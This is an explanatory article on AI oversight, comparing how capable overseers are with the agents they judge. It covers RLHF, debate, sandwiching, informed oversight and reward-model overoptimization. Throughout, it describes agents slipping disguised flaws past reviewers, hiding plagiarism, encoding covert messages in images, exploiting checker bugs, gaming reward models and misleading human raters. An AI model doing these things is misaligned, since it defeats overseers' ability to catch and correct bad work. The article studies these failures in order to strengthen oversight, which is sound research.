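# Which AI safety arguments assume an overseer smarter than the agent

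## What does it mean for an overseer to be stronger or weaker than an agent?

In AI safety, an overseer judges what an AI system, called the agent, does. These judgments shape how developers train the agent or determine whether its work goes ahead. The overseer can be a person, another model, or a person working with models. Researchers have proposed many ways of arranging oversight to make the agent safe to use, and most proposals include an argument for why they should work. These arguments make assumptions about whether the overseer or the agent is more capable. Some require an overseer smarter than the agent and others do not, and a proposal's name rarely indicates which.

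In a basic training loop, the agent attempts a task, usually many times, and the overseer scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chatbot developers do this with human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as very effective when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. That condition matters because the algorithm uses only the scores and has no separate measure of how good an action really is. Training raises the average score, so when the overseer mistakenly scores an action higher than it deserves, training rewards the agent for that mistake.

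Suppose customers complain that a company's website keeps logging them out. A coding agent submits a patch that renews a customer's login session at every click, so active customers stay logged in. All the tests pass. But the company's password reset didn't end old sessions, because it relied on them expiring within an hour. With the patch, a thief who is already inside an account can stay there by clicking now and then, even after the owner changes the password. The flaw lies in how two files interact, and the patch changes only one of them. A human reviewer has to approve or reject the patch. If the reviewer approves it, and approvals feed into training, the agent becomes a little more likely to write such patches, whether or not it knew about the flaw.

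People do miss flaws of this sort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that delivered correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, while others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

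### What goes into "smarter"

Whether a smarter reviewer would have caught the login flaw depends on what the reviewer is smarter at. Knowledge helps, because someone who has seen session bugs before will ask what else depended on the old timeout. Reasoning power is the separate ability to trace a change through the code and work out what follows, and a reviewer can have plenty of it while knowing nothing about logins.

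A shortage of time can cancel an overseer's other advantages. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, points out that an agent no better than its reviewers still gets flawed work past them if it writes faster than they can read. The paper's simple model covers changes built on outdated project knowledge, but the same arithmetic applies to flaws in general. Suppose the agent submits r patches a day, reviewers can read c of them, a fraction f have a flaw, and reviewers catch a flaw in a patch they read with probability d. When r is at least c, the number of flawed patches that get through each day is f × (r − c × d). Suppose one patch in ten has a flaw, and reviewers read ten patches a day and catch 80% of the flaws in them. With the same reviewers, the number of flawed patches that get through rises from 0.2 a day when the agent submits ten to 9.2 a day when it submits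 a hundred.

Either side can have information the other lacks. The agent has run the code and seen the logs, while a reviewer who sees only the finished patch has not. Even a much smarter overseer can fail for lack of such information, a problem known as informed oversight. But the reviewer may have heard in a meeting that the security team counts on the one-hour timeout. Gholinejad argues that much of what makes a change correct lies in decisions like this one, outside the code, and that no agent, however capable, can infer a decision that left no trace.

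Finally, checking work is a different skill from producing it. A reviewer who could never have written the session code can still log in on two browsers, change the password in one, and see whether the other stays logged in. The hard part is thinking of the test, which takes only two minutes to run. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on a milder version of this advantage, in which narrow specialists cannot solve a problem that spans several fields but can often say which answers are definitely wrong. A cardiologist might rule out a heart condition without being able to name the right diagnosis. The paper uses these judgments to evaluate models on medical and financial questions that no single specialist could answer.

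So an overseer can be ahead of the agent on one of these and behind on another, and "stronger" needs a more exact meaning. For oversight, the useful comparison is whether the overseer, with the time and information it actually has, can tell a flawed patch from a sound one at least as well as the agent could. The capability gap is the difference between their abilities on the task at hand, and it is reversed when the agent is stronger. The gap can differ from task to task within one project. In Gholinejad's example, engineers can still verify a change to a pricing rule when they can no longer verify a database migration. An overseer may also not use the ability it has. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates oversight capacity, which includes expertise and resources such as staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight an organization achieves, since a company may skip checks to save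 money.

### With help and without

The answer also depends on who counts as the overseer. A bare overseer works without AI help and is usually a human. An assisted overseer is that person plus AI helpers, such as critics, debaters or copies of the agent. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a simple form in which human raters get an AI assistant that points out flaws in an output or automates part of the rating.

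*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that shows how much help can matter. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, from the MMLU benchmark, contained exam questions that often call for specialist knowledge. The other, from the QuALITY benchmark, contained questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer. Participants answered some questions alone and others while chatting with a language model that was often wrong.

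| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The same people were weaker than the model on their own but stronger than it with assistance. An argument that requires an overseer stronger than the agent could therefore hold only when they have assistance.

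The lead came partly from the kind of mistakes this model made, though. Participants learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They would have much less to go on with a model whose errors look just like its correct answers. Help also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that, in general, assistance has to make errors easier to detect. If it leads people to repeat the model's errors, their feedback will reward those errors. The paper points to one promising design, in which raters receive search results and evidence but not the model's verdict.

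### Three kinds of premise

Arguments for oversight proposals fall into three groups according to what they assume about strength.

The most familiar assumption is that the overseer is stronger than the agent. If the agent submits a patch with a login flaw, the reviewer notices the flaw and rejects the patch, and training then makes the agent less likely to write such patches. The overseer may be a human with helpers, so a proposal can concede that the human alone is weaker than the agent and still make this assumption, provided it can show that the human and helpers together remain stronger.

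Other arguments have two equally strong agents check each other, with the overseer as referee. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as a setup in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or weaker model decides between them. A second copy of the coding agent, rewarded for finding fault with the patch, might propose the two-browser test, and the reviewer would then only have to run it. Equal strength matters because a critic much weaker than the agent that wrote the patch might never think of the test.

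In the remaining group, the overseer is weaker than the agent, and something else has to make up the difference. That could be the structure of the task, if it splits into pieces small enough to judge or if a correct answer is easy to recognize. It could also be the agent's own generalization, meaning what it learns from imperfect scores beyond the scores themselves. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor need only draw out what the model already knows. They also warn that the model may learn to copy its supervisor, errors included. Experiments in which weak models train strong ones test which of the two happens.

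Any of these arguments can provide a guarantee, meaning a conclusion that follows from stated premises. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

### When a simple checker is enough

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a weak overseer being enough. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small trusted program, the kernel, must check every proof. Neither the kernel nor the independent checkers run alongside it have any mathematical insight. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those checkers accepted the entire proof in three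 minutes and fifteen seconds on 64 processor threads.

Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they could follow it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four machine checks that all finished without errors on 21 November. The readable guide that Rubinstein posted the next day was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

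The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library. The code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof. Using several checkers addresses a worry Breitner describes, that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to prove the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but AI models had become very good at finding such bugs.

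The method needs an exact statement of success and a mechanical test for it, and people are still responsible for the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was a lucky case because it can be defined in a couple of lines using a trusted library, whereas a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

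The statement for the login patch would have to be something like "stops the unwanted logouts and breaks nothing that anyone relies on", and no kernel can check that. The company's tests check only part of this, and the patch passes all of them. Burns and colleagues write that people would want to know whether code from a superhuman assistant follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, among other things. For most work that people hand to AI systems, nobody has defined success precisely enough for a machine to test it.

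### Building a reversed gap on purpose

To study what happens when the agent is stronger, researchers need an overseer that is weaker than the agent, and they need the right answers to grade the overseer against. They usually get both by deliberately limiting the overseer.

The direct way to make an overseer weaker than the agent is to use a weaker model. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a small model's labels. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use weaker models as judges in place of humans. Another way is to give the overseer less information or fewer tools. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a set-up in which the same model plays every role, but the judge cannot see the text that the question is about. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark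 for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the agent, but not the judge, a calculator for grade-school math problems.

Each of these makes the overseer weaker in one respect, and the choice affects the result. Kenton and colleagues found that judges who lacked the text did better with debate than when answering alone, but results were mixed on tasks without hidden information. A weak model may also be a poor substitute for a person. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. But some of those AI judges started at around 85%, so they had less room to improve.

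Sandwiching keeps humans in the overseer's role. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training have to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and they can't consult clinicians or textbooks.

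Bowman and colleagues' experiment relaxed this design. It used an answer key instead of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a stronger agent would not see. The time limit produced much of the gap on the reading task, since the story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers also excluded two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help and beaten the model. With those two included, the overseer would not reliably have been weaker than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to software. Non-experts steered a model that drafts product requirements, and the aim was to approach the quality of expert supervision.

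Sandwiching needs experts who are more capable than the model to grade the results, so it cannot reproduce the case where the agent outperforms everyone. Bowman and colleagues hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt across many tasks and increasingly capable models, so that people eventually trust it enough to use it without the experts.

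## Is a smarter overseer enough?

Even an overseer smarter than the agent can fail to notice that the agent did something bad, and so fail to give it a low score, when the agent knows something about its own work that the overseer doesn't. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this problem, called the informed oversight problem, in 2016.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a system that learns to write original novels from a collection of human ones. By many measures the system is less intelligent than the person who scores it. But it can reword one of the novels it learned from by some simple scheme and submit the result. The person reads a good novel and gives it a high score. A text search finds no match because the wording has changed. The person would easily spot the copying by comparing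 the two books, but doesn't know which book is the source. If there are 100,000 candidates and each comparison takes ten minutes, checking them all takes more than 16,000 hours.

Real models produce disguised copies too. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it. None of these documents credited their sources, and they got past built-in plagiarism detectors. Earlier evaluations had asked experts how novel and feasible such ideas were, rather than asking them to search for sources. The study shows that copying is hard to catch, but not whether the models had any record of where the ideas came from.

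### What the scores have to get right

Arbital's 2016 encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. A strong overseer B has a utility function U, which measures how good each possible output y really is. A weaker agent A produces an output and receives B's score, B(y), as its reward. B wants the scores to make A try its hardest to produce outputs with high U. The scores do this if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A.

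"Efficient" has a technical meaning here, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains by comparison with stock prices. A price can turn out to be wrong, but ordinary investors can't reliably predict in which direction. In the same way, B's scores are efficient relative to A if A cannot predict that B will score a given output too high or too low. Write E_A for A's expectation, given everything A knows. Then

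E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] + E_A[B(y) − U(y)].

The last term is the error that A can foresee. If it is zero for every output, the output A expects to score best is also the one it expects to be best. If it is positive for some outputs, A has a reason to choose those even when they are worse.

Suppose the system writes an original novel worth 6, and B scores it 6. A reworded copy is worth 0 as an original novel, but B doesn't recognize it and gives it 9. Because the system made the copy, it can predict this 9-point error and get a higher score by copying. If B's scores instead varied by two points in ways the system couldn't predict, that variation would give it no reason to copy.

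Whether an overseer meets the condition depends on what it knows about the output's quality compared with the agent, not on how intelligent it is. An overseer of modest ability can meet it as long as the agent knows nothing more about that quality. If the agent has even one extra fact that settles how good the output is, a brilliant overseer still fails.

### Outputs that intelligence cannot check

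Greater intelligence does not guarantee that an overseer can work out the missing fact. Arbital illustrates this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard one-way function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random.

Suppose B wants strings that SHA-256 produces from inputs beginning with 111. Let the rest of the input be 128 bits long, since if it were much longer, almost every string would qualify. A picks 128 bits, puts 111 in front, runs the function once and gives B the result, which looks like 256 random bits. To learn whether it came from a suitable input, B would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ inputs one after another. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. B can therefore be far smarter than A and still not know what score to give.

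This case is easy to solve because A can hand over the input. B runs the function once, sees that the result matches and awards a high score. A comment under Arbital's entry points out that A can justify its answer here, and that B can easily give it a reason to do so. B can refuse to reward strings that arrive without an input.

If B instead wants a random string and forbids the ones that SHA-256 produces from those inputs, an honest A picks a string at random but can't show B that it is allowed, because no short proof exists that a string is not on the forbidden list. A dishonest A picks a forbidden string and has every reason to withhold the input, which is a short proof that the string is forbidden, so B has to give both strings the same score.

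Taylor and colleagues describe a more realistic version. One system draws pictures of cats, and another has to check that they carry no hidden messages to a third party. The first system encrypts a message with the third party's public key and puts it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would look random anyway. The overseer doesn't have the private key, so it cannot tell these pictures from ones without a message, however clever it is.

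Most real work has arguments for and against it, and those against it are harder to get from an agent optimizing for a high score. The coding agent's login patch from the previous section is like the forbidden strings in this respect. A two-minute test with two browsers would prove that the patch has a flaw, but no check that short could prove that it doesn't break anything.

### Losing the lead by thinking

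Under the name "adequate oversight", Christiano considered the idea that the overseer might only need to start out better informed than the agent. That lead may not last, because the agent may find arguments while choosing its output that the overseer never sees.

Suppose a senior engineer knows everything that the coding agent knows about the company's software, and more. Both spend an hour on the login patch. The agent happens to follow the session code into the password reset and discovers that the reset relied on the old timeout. The engineer spends the hour on the database and the payment page, and doesn't make this discovery, though she would have understood it at once. The agent now knows the most important fact about the patch and the engineer doesn't, even though the agent knew less at the start and is still the weaker programmer.

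More time helps, but the engineer would have to explore every path the agent might have taken, while the agent only has to take one. So an overseer needs a way to learn what the agent found on the path it took.

### What an overseer would have to know

Christiano later tried to define what such an overseer must know. The property is called ascription universality, and its definition relies on epistemic dominance, a relation between two sets of beliefs.

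An obvious definition would require the overseer to be more accurate than the agent about everything. No overseer could meet that, because even learning a true fact moves some beliefs the wrong way. If the overseer learns that a novel shares a plot twist with an older book, it will become more suspicious, even if the novel is original. Christiano's definition therefore asks whom an observer would trust. Let E be the observer's expectation, E_B the overseer's and E_A the agent's. The overseer dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

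E[X | Φ] = E[E_B[X] | Φ].

Dominance means that whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, the observer's best guess is still what they expect the overseer to say. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of plagiarism at 5%, while the agent's inner workings amount to a belief of 99%. If an observer who hears both numbers sides with the agent, they are treating the agent as better informed, so dominance fails. Dominance holds only if the observer would stay at 5%, which makes sense if the overseer has already taken into account whatever made the agent so sure.

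The overseer's beliefs are defined as the answers it gives when asked. The agent might hide what it knows, so the definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one could infer a chess program's beliefs from its moves by assuming it is trying to win. An ascription is unreasonable if it supplies the knowledge itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, even though it gives the right answer when asked. An overseer is ascription universal if it dominates every computation under this definition. Some computation will always be too complex for any fixed overseer, so the overseer has to become more powerful as the agent does, and Christiano hoped that it would need to be only slightly more powerful than the agent. One proposal for building such an overseer is amplification, which combines a person with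 many copies of a model.

If the overseer dominates the agent, we trust the overseer's beliefs even after hearing the agent's. The overseer scores each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the agent picks the action with the higher score. The overseer therefore believes that the chosen action is better than the alternative, and we should believe it too. This argument depends on the agent continuing to choose high-scoring actions in new situations. It also establishes only what an observer should expect. An agent's trick might still work by luck, and a user who knows things that the engineers don't may have no reason to share the engineers' trust.

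Knowing everything the agent knows can be much easier than doing the agent's work. Christiano's example is linear regression, which finds the best weights for a formula, such as one that predicts house prices from floor area and distance to the city center. Working out good weights by hand from 10,000 sales would be very tedious. But once the computer has found them, a person can read them and see what the formula relies on. The person probably knows everything the regression has learned.

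Large neural networks are harder to oversee, because much of what they have learned may not be in a form that people can read. An overseer could rely on the system's track record instead. If a mathematician's hunches have turned out true whenever someone found a proof, it is reasonable to give the next one some credit. But a system that makes true statements wherever people can check them, to earn trust it means to exploit later, would have the same record. To distinguish it from a trustworthy system, the overseer would need to know what goes on inside it.

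### Attempts at a repair

One remedy is therefore transparency, which means letting the overseer see the agent's thought process as well as its output. If the novel-writing system looks up books in an external library, the overseer can read a list of those books. If the system has memorized a book in its weights, someone first has to find out how the weights store it. Arbital's entry objects that this remedy depends on understanding the agent's mental architecture, and favors one that assumes less. Research on eliciting latent knowledge looks for ways to get a model to reveal the information it has without requiring a complete understanding of its internals.

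Even a perfect view of the finished agent might not be enough. In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger imagines a deceptive system and then replaces it with a giant lookup table that gives the same output in every situation. The table takes the same harmful actions but has no hidden thoughts to find. Something similar can happen in real agents, because training can put the results of a harmful computation into a model that doesn't carry out the computation itself. This could happen through distillation, where a fast model learns to copy a slower and more capable system. Hubinger concludes that a practical guarantee may require transparency about the training process as well as the agent.

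Another remedy, which Taylor and colleagues credit to Christiano, is to have the agent produce a report with each action and reward it for making the report informative. The novelist's report might list the books the story copies from. Nobody knows what form such reports should take in general, since a list of books would not reveal a hidden message in a picture or an offense that nobody had thought of.

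The rewards also conflict. In the earlier example, an honest novel scores 6 and an unrecognized copy scores 9. Suppose a confession lowers the copy's score to 0 but earns w points for being informative. The system then does best by copying and keeping quiet if w is less than 9, and by copying and confessing if w is more than 9, so no value of w makes the honest novel the best choice.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes a way around this. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, remembers all earlier explanations, and rewards only new information. The first confessed copy then earns 9 + w. After that the overseer recognizes the trick, so the next copy earns nothing, while the honest novel earns 6. Each attempt is a separate episode, so the system gains nothing by saving its tricks for later.

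Saunders lists several weaknesses in the method. Training becomes harder because each kind of explanation earns a reward only once. An agent may also learn a deceptive trick well before it can explain it, and nobody can detect the problem in the meantime. Finally, the explanations must help the overseer recognize the next case. They fail to do this for the forbidden SHA-256 strings, because revealing the input behind one string doesn't help the overseer tell the next one from a random string.

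*Improbable Oversight* takes yet another route.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes that an overseer who seldom catches an offense can make up for it with a larger penalty. If the overseer recognizes one copied novel in a thousand, a penalty of about 3,000 points is enough to make copying not worth the risk in the example above. But an agent that learns from its scores may go through most of its training without receiving the penalty. And if the overseer can only guess at one of 2¹²⁸ inputs, the penalty would have to be absurdly large.

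### Monitors that miss what is in front of them

In the cases so far, the overseer lacked a fact. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how often AI monitors fail to use facts they do have. Nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, read short sessions from a service that many customers share. In each session, a user asked for a personal detail and an assistant stated one. The monitor had to block the session if the detail belonged to another customer and approve it otherwise. Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean sessions they approved, so guessing gives 50%.

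A short theorem caps what any monitor can achieve from a single session:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks and clean sessions look, from 0 when they look exactly alike to 1 when they never overlap. At 0, all nine models scored about 50%, and no monitor could do better. At 1, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type of data, such as a delivery address of "O+". A 20-line program scored 100% on these sessions, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

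Xu detected no link between a model's capability and its shortfall (Spearman correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), though with nine models only a large effect would have shown up. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field helped much more. In the seven models Xu tested with and without this instruction, it raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. Xu leaves open whether capability explains the rest of the gap.

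The monitors needed more information and a rule for using it to detect leaks that looked exactly like clean sessions. Xu gave some monitors a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed, and gave others the user's true stored value.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
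| The true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100.0% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to guess what the second run would be, and their guesses matched the real run 1.2% of the time. The models are older and most of the sessions were synthetic, so a current model might well spot an address of "O+" without a hint. But the 50% ceiling on indistinguishable sessions applies to every model, however capable.

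### What changes when the agent is smarter

An overseer can therefore be smarter than the agent and still reward bad work. Giving a smarter overseer the right information often solves this problem. If someone hands it the source novel, it sees the copying, and if it reads the agent's notes on the password reset, it rejects the patch. To defend an overseer against deliberate attacks, Christiano hoped to make it smarter than the agent and also let it watch the agent think, so that it could concentrate on the attack the agent was actually planning.

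When the agent is smarter than the overseer, the overseer may get all the information and still not understand it. The agent can foresee errors that come from the overseer's reasoning as well as from missing facts, which gives it many more ways to earn a score that its work doesn't deserve. The overseer also finds it harder to judge whether an explanation is complete or a reassuring argument is sound. Some checks still work, since even a very weak overseer can run SHA-256 on an input the agent hands over. But a reviewer could read every line of the agent's reasoning about the login patch and still not see how the patch lets a thief stay logged in.

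## Does reward modeling need a judge who can tell good work from bad?

During training, a coding agent writes far more patches than any reviewer could read. Reward modeling addresses this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict the reviewer's judgments, and most RLHF works this way. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as a general way to train agents on work that has no built-in score, such as software engineering or running a business.

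The overseer first compares pairs of outputs, such as two patches for the same bug, and picks the better one each time. Developers then fit a reward model r to these choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write in this form:

P(overseer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β)).

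The constant β sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, if one patch is one point better than another, the overseer picks it 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the overseer's actual choices most likely. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn higher scores from the reward model. A simpler alternative, best-of-n, has the agent write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

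The overseer's competence affects reward modeling only through the comparisons. Suppose reviewers compare the login patch, which lets a thief stay logged in, with a sound but more complicated one, and 70% of them pick the login patch because it is easier to read. The best-fitting scores then put it ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. A reward model that predicts the reviewers perfectly therefore gives the agent more reward for the insecure patch.

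### Is checking easier than doing?

Reward modeling allows the agent to be better than the overseer at doing the work, as long as the overseer can still check it. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", which would let people train agents to do things they can't do themselves. For example, a code reviewer could judge a patch without being able to write it.

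Some tasks fit this premise well. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models learned to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used addition and logic puzzles for the same reason, since a single wrong digit shows that a sum is wrong. The premise can also hold for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking a fact to picking a name from a list, which is easier than remembering the name.

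The assumption that work is easier to judge than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues point out, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right can answer the question. They argue that the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to judge than to write. Their argument depends on bad explanations looking worse than good ones.

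Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one when a task has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a big board is easy to hit but its exact edge can be hard to locate. For example, an agent needs only one of the many ways to stop a website from logging people out, but the reviewer has to decide whether that particular fix breaks anything. Leike and colleagues give other examples that people cannot evaluate unaided, including machine code, a folded protein, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. For these, they propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate harder ones.

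A checker who follows every step of a proposed Hamiltonian cycle will notice if it is broken, but a flawed patch can look sound to its reviewer. A reviewer who is good at checking honest work may therefore still be bad at catching flaws that training has selected for being hard to see.

### When does a hidden flaw pay?

Suppose honest attempts to fix the login problem earn approval 60% of the time. The others visibly fail, or the reviewer can't follow them. The agent can also submit a quick patch with a disguised flaw, which the reviewer catches with probability d and otherwise approves. The disguised patch does better on average when

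1 − d > 0.6, or d < 0.4.

If the reviewer catches half of the disguised flaws, a hundred disguised patches get 50 approvals and a hundred honest ones get 60, so training favors honest work. If the reviewer becomes somewhat worse and catches only 30%, the disguised patches get 70 approvals and training favors them instead.

If honest work earns approval at rate a and the reviewer catches disguised flaws at rate d, honest work earns approval more often than disguised flawed work as long as a + d is more than 1. A more capable agent may hide flaws better, which lowers d, but its honest work also succeeds more often, which raises a. If honest patches earned approval 90% of the time, a reviewer who caught 15% of disguised flaws would be good enough. The danger is greatest on tasks where honest work often fails and flaws are hard to see, which are also the tasks where people most want help from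 a stronger agent.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Some reviewer mistakes do little harm. If a tired reviewer sometimes clicks the wrong button, other reviewers' choices will outvote the error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were randomized and 75.7% when half were. The score fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random.

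In Aouad and colleagues' model, the maximum improvement that training can make to the agent's answers grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training moves the agent from its starting point. This holds whether the labels are noisy or exact. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the maximum by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but those experiments used a large reward model's preferences as the "true" ones, so the labels had no consistent bias against the truth.

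Noisy labels can also make a reward model prefer longer answers, which an agent can exploit. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on labels that the researchers had swapped at random. As the noise increased, the models' scores depended more on length, and even a model trained on pure noise tended to prefer longer answers.

If every reviewer overlooks flaws that involve two files, a hundred reviews of the login patch will produce a hundred approvals, and the reward model will learn with great confidence that the patch is good. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to absorb consistent errors in one direction, and that more data alone doesn't reliably remove them. This is the foreseeable error from the previous section, and optimization finds it because exploiting it works every time.

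*CleanRM* (2026) notes that when the error rate varies from item to item, noisy labels alone generally don't reveal where the errors are. It proposes adding a small set of clean labels. For the login patch, those would have to come from someone who can see the flaw, so the method still needs some competent judgments, though fewer.

### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an agent is optimized too far against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its judgments on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized an agent against each one.

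At first both scores rose. Then the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained agent and the original one, a measure of how much the agent's outputs have changed. The gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: x(α − βx)
- Reinforcement learning: x(α − β log x)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects the damage from overoptimization. This β is unrelated to the noise constant above. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at x = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models gave smaller values of β, and more data also helped.

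Gao and colleagues show that simple random noise can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. They attribute the fall mainly to the agent producing answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. A rule such as "longer answers are better" may work on ordinary answers but fail on extremely long ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

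Fresh labels can repair some of this. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues describe, an agent learned to exploit a frozen reward model, and its actual game score collapsed while its predicted score climbed. If people keep labeling during training, they can correct the reward model, but only for the tricks they recognize.

The experiment also offers a little evidence about stronger agents. A 6-billion-parameter agent overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. But they tried only those two sizes, and thought neither agent was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. Since the gold model was right by definition, they also could not measure the harm from an overseer's own mistakes.

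### When people are the ones misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured that harm with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the question task, the reward came from models of human judgment, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which was similar to how people in a pilot study had checked code.

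The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also became much worse at catching wrong work:

| Share of wrong outputs that people caught | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
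| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

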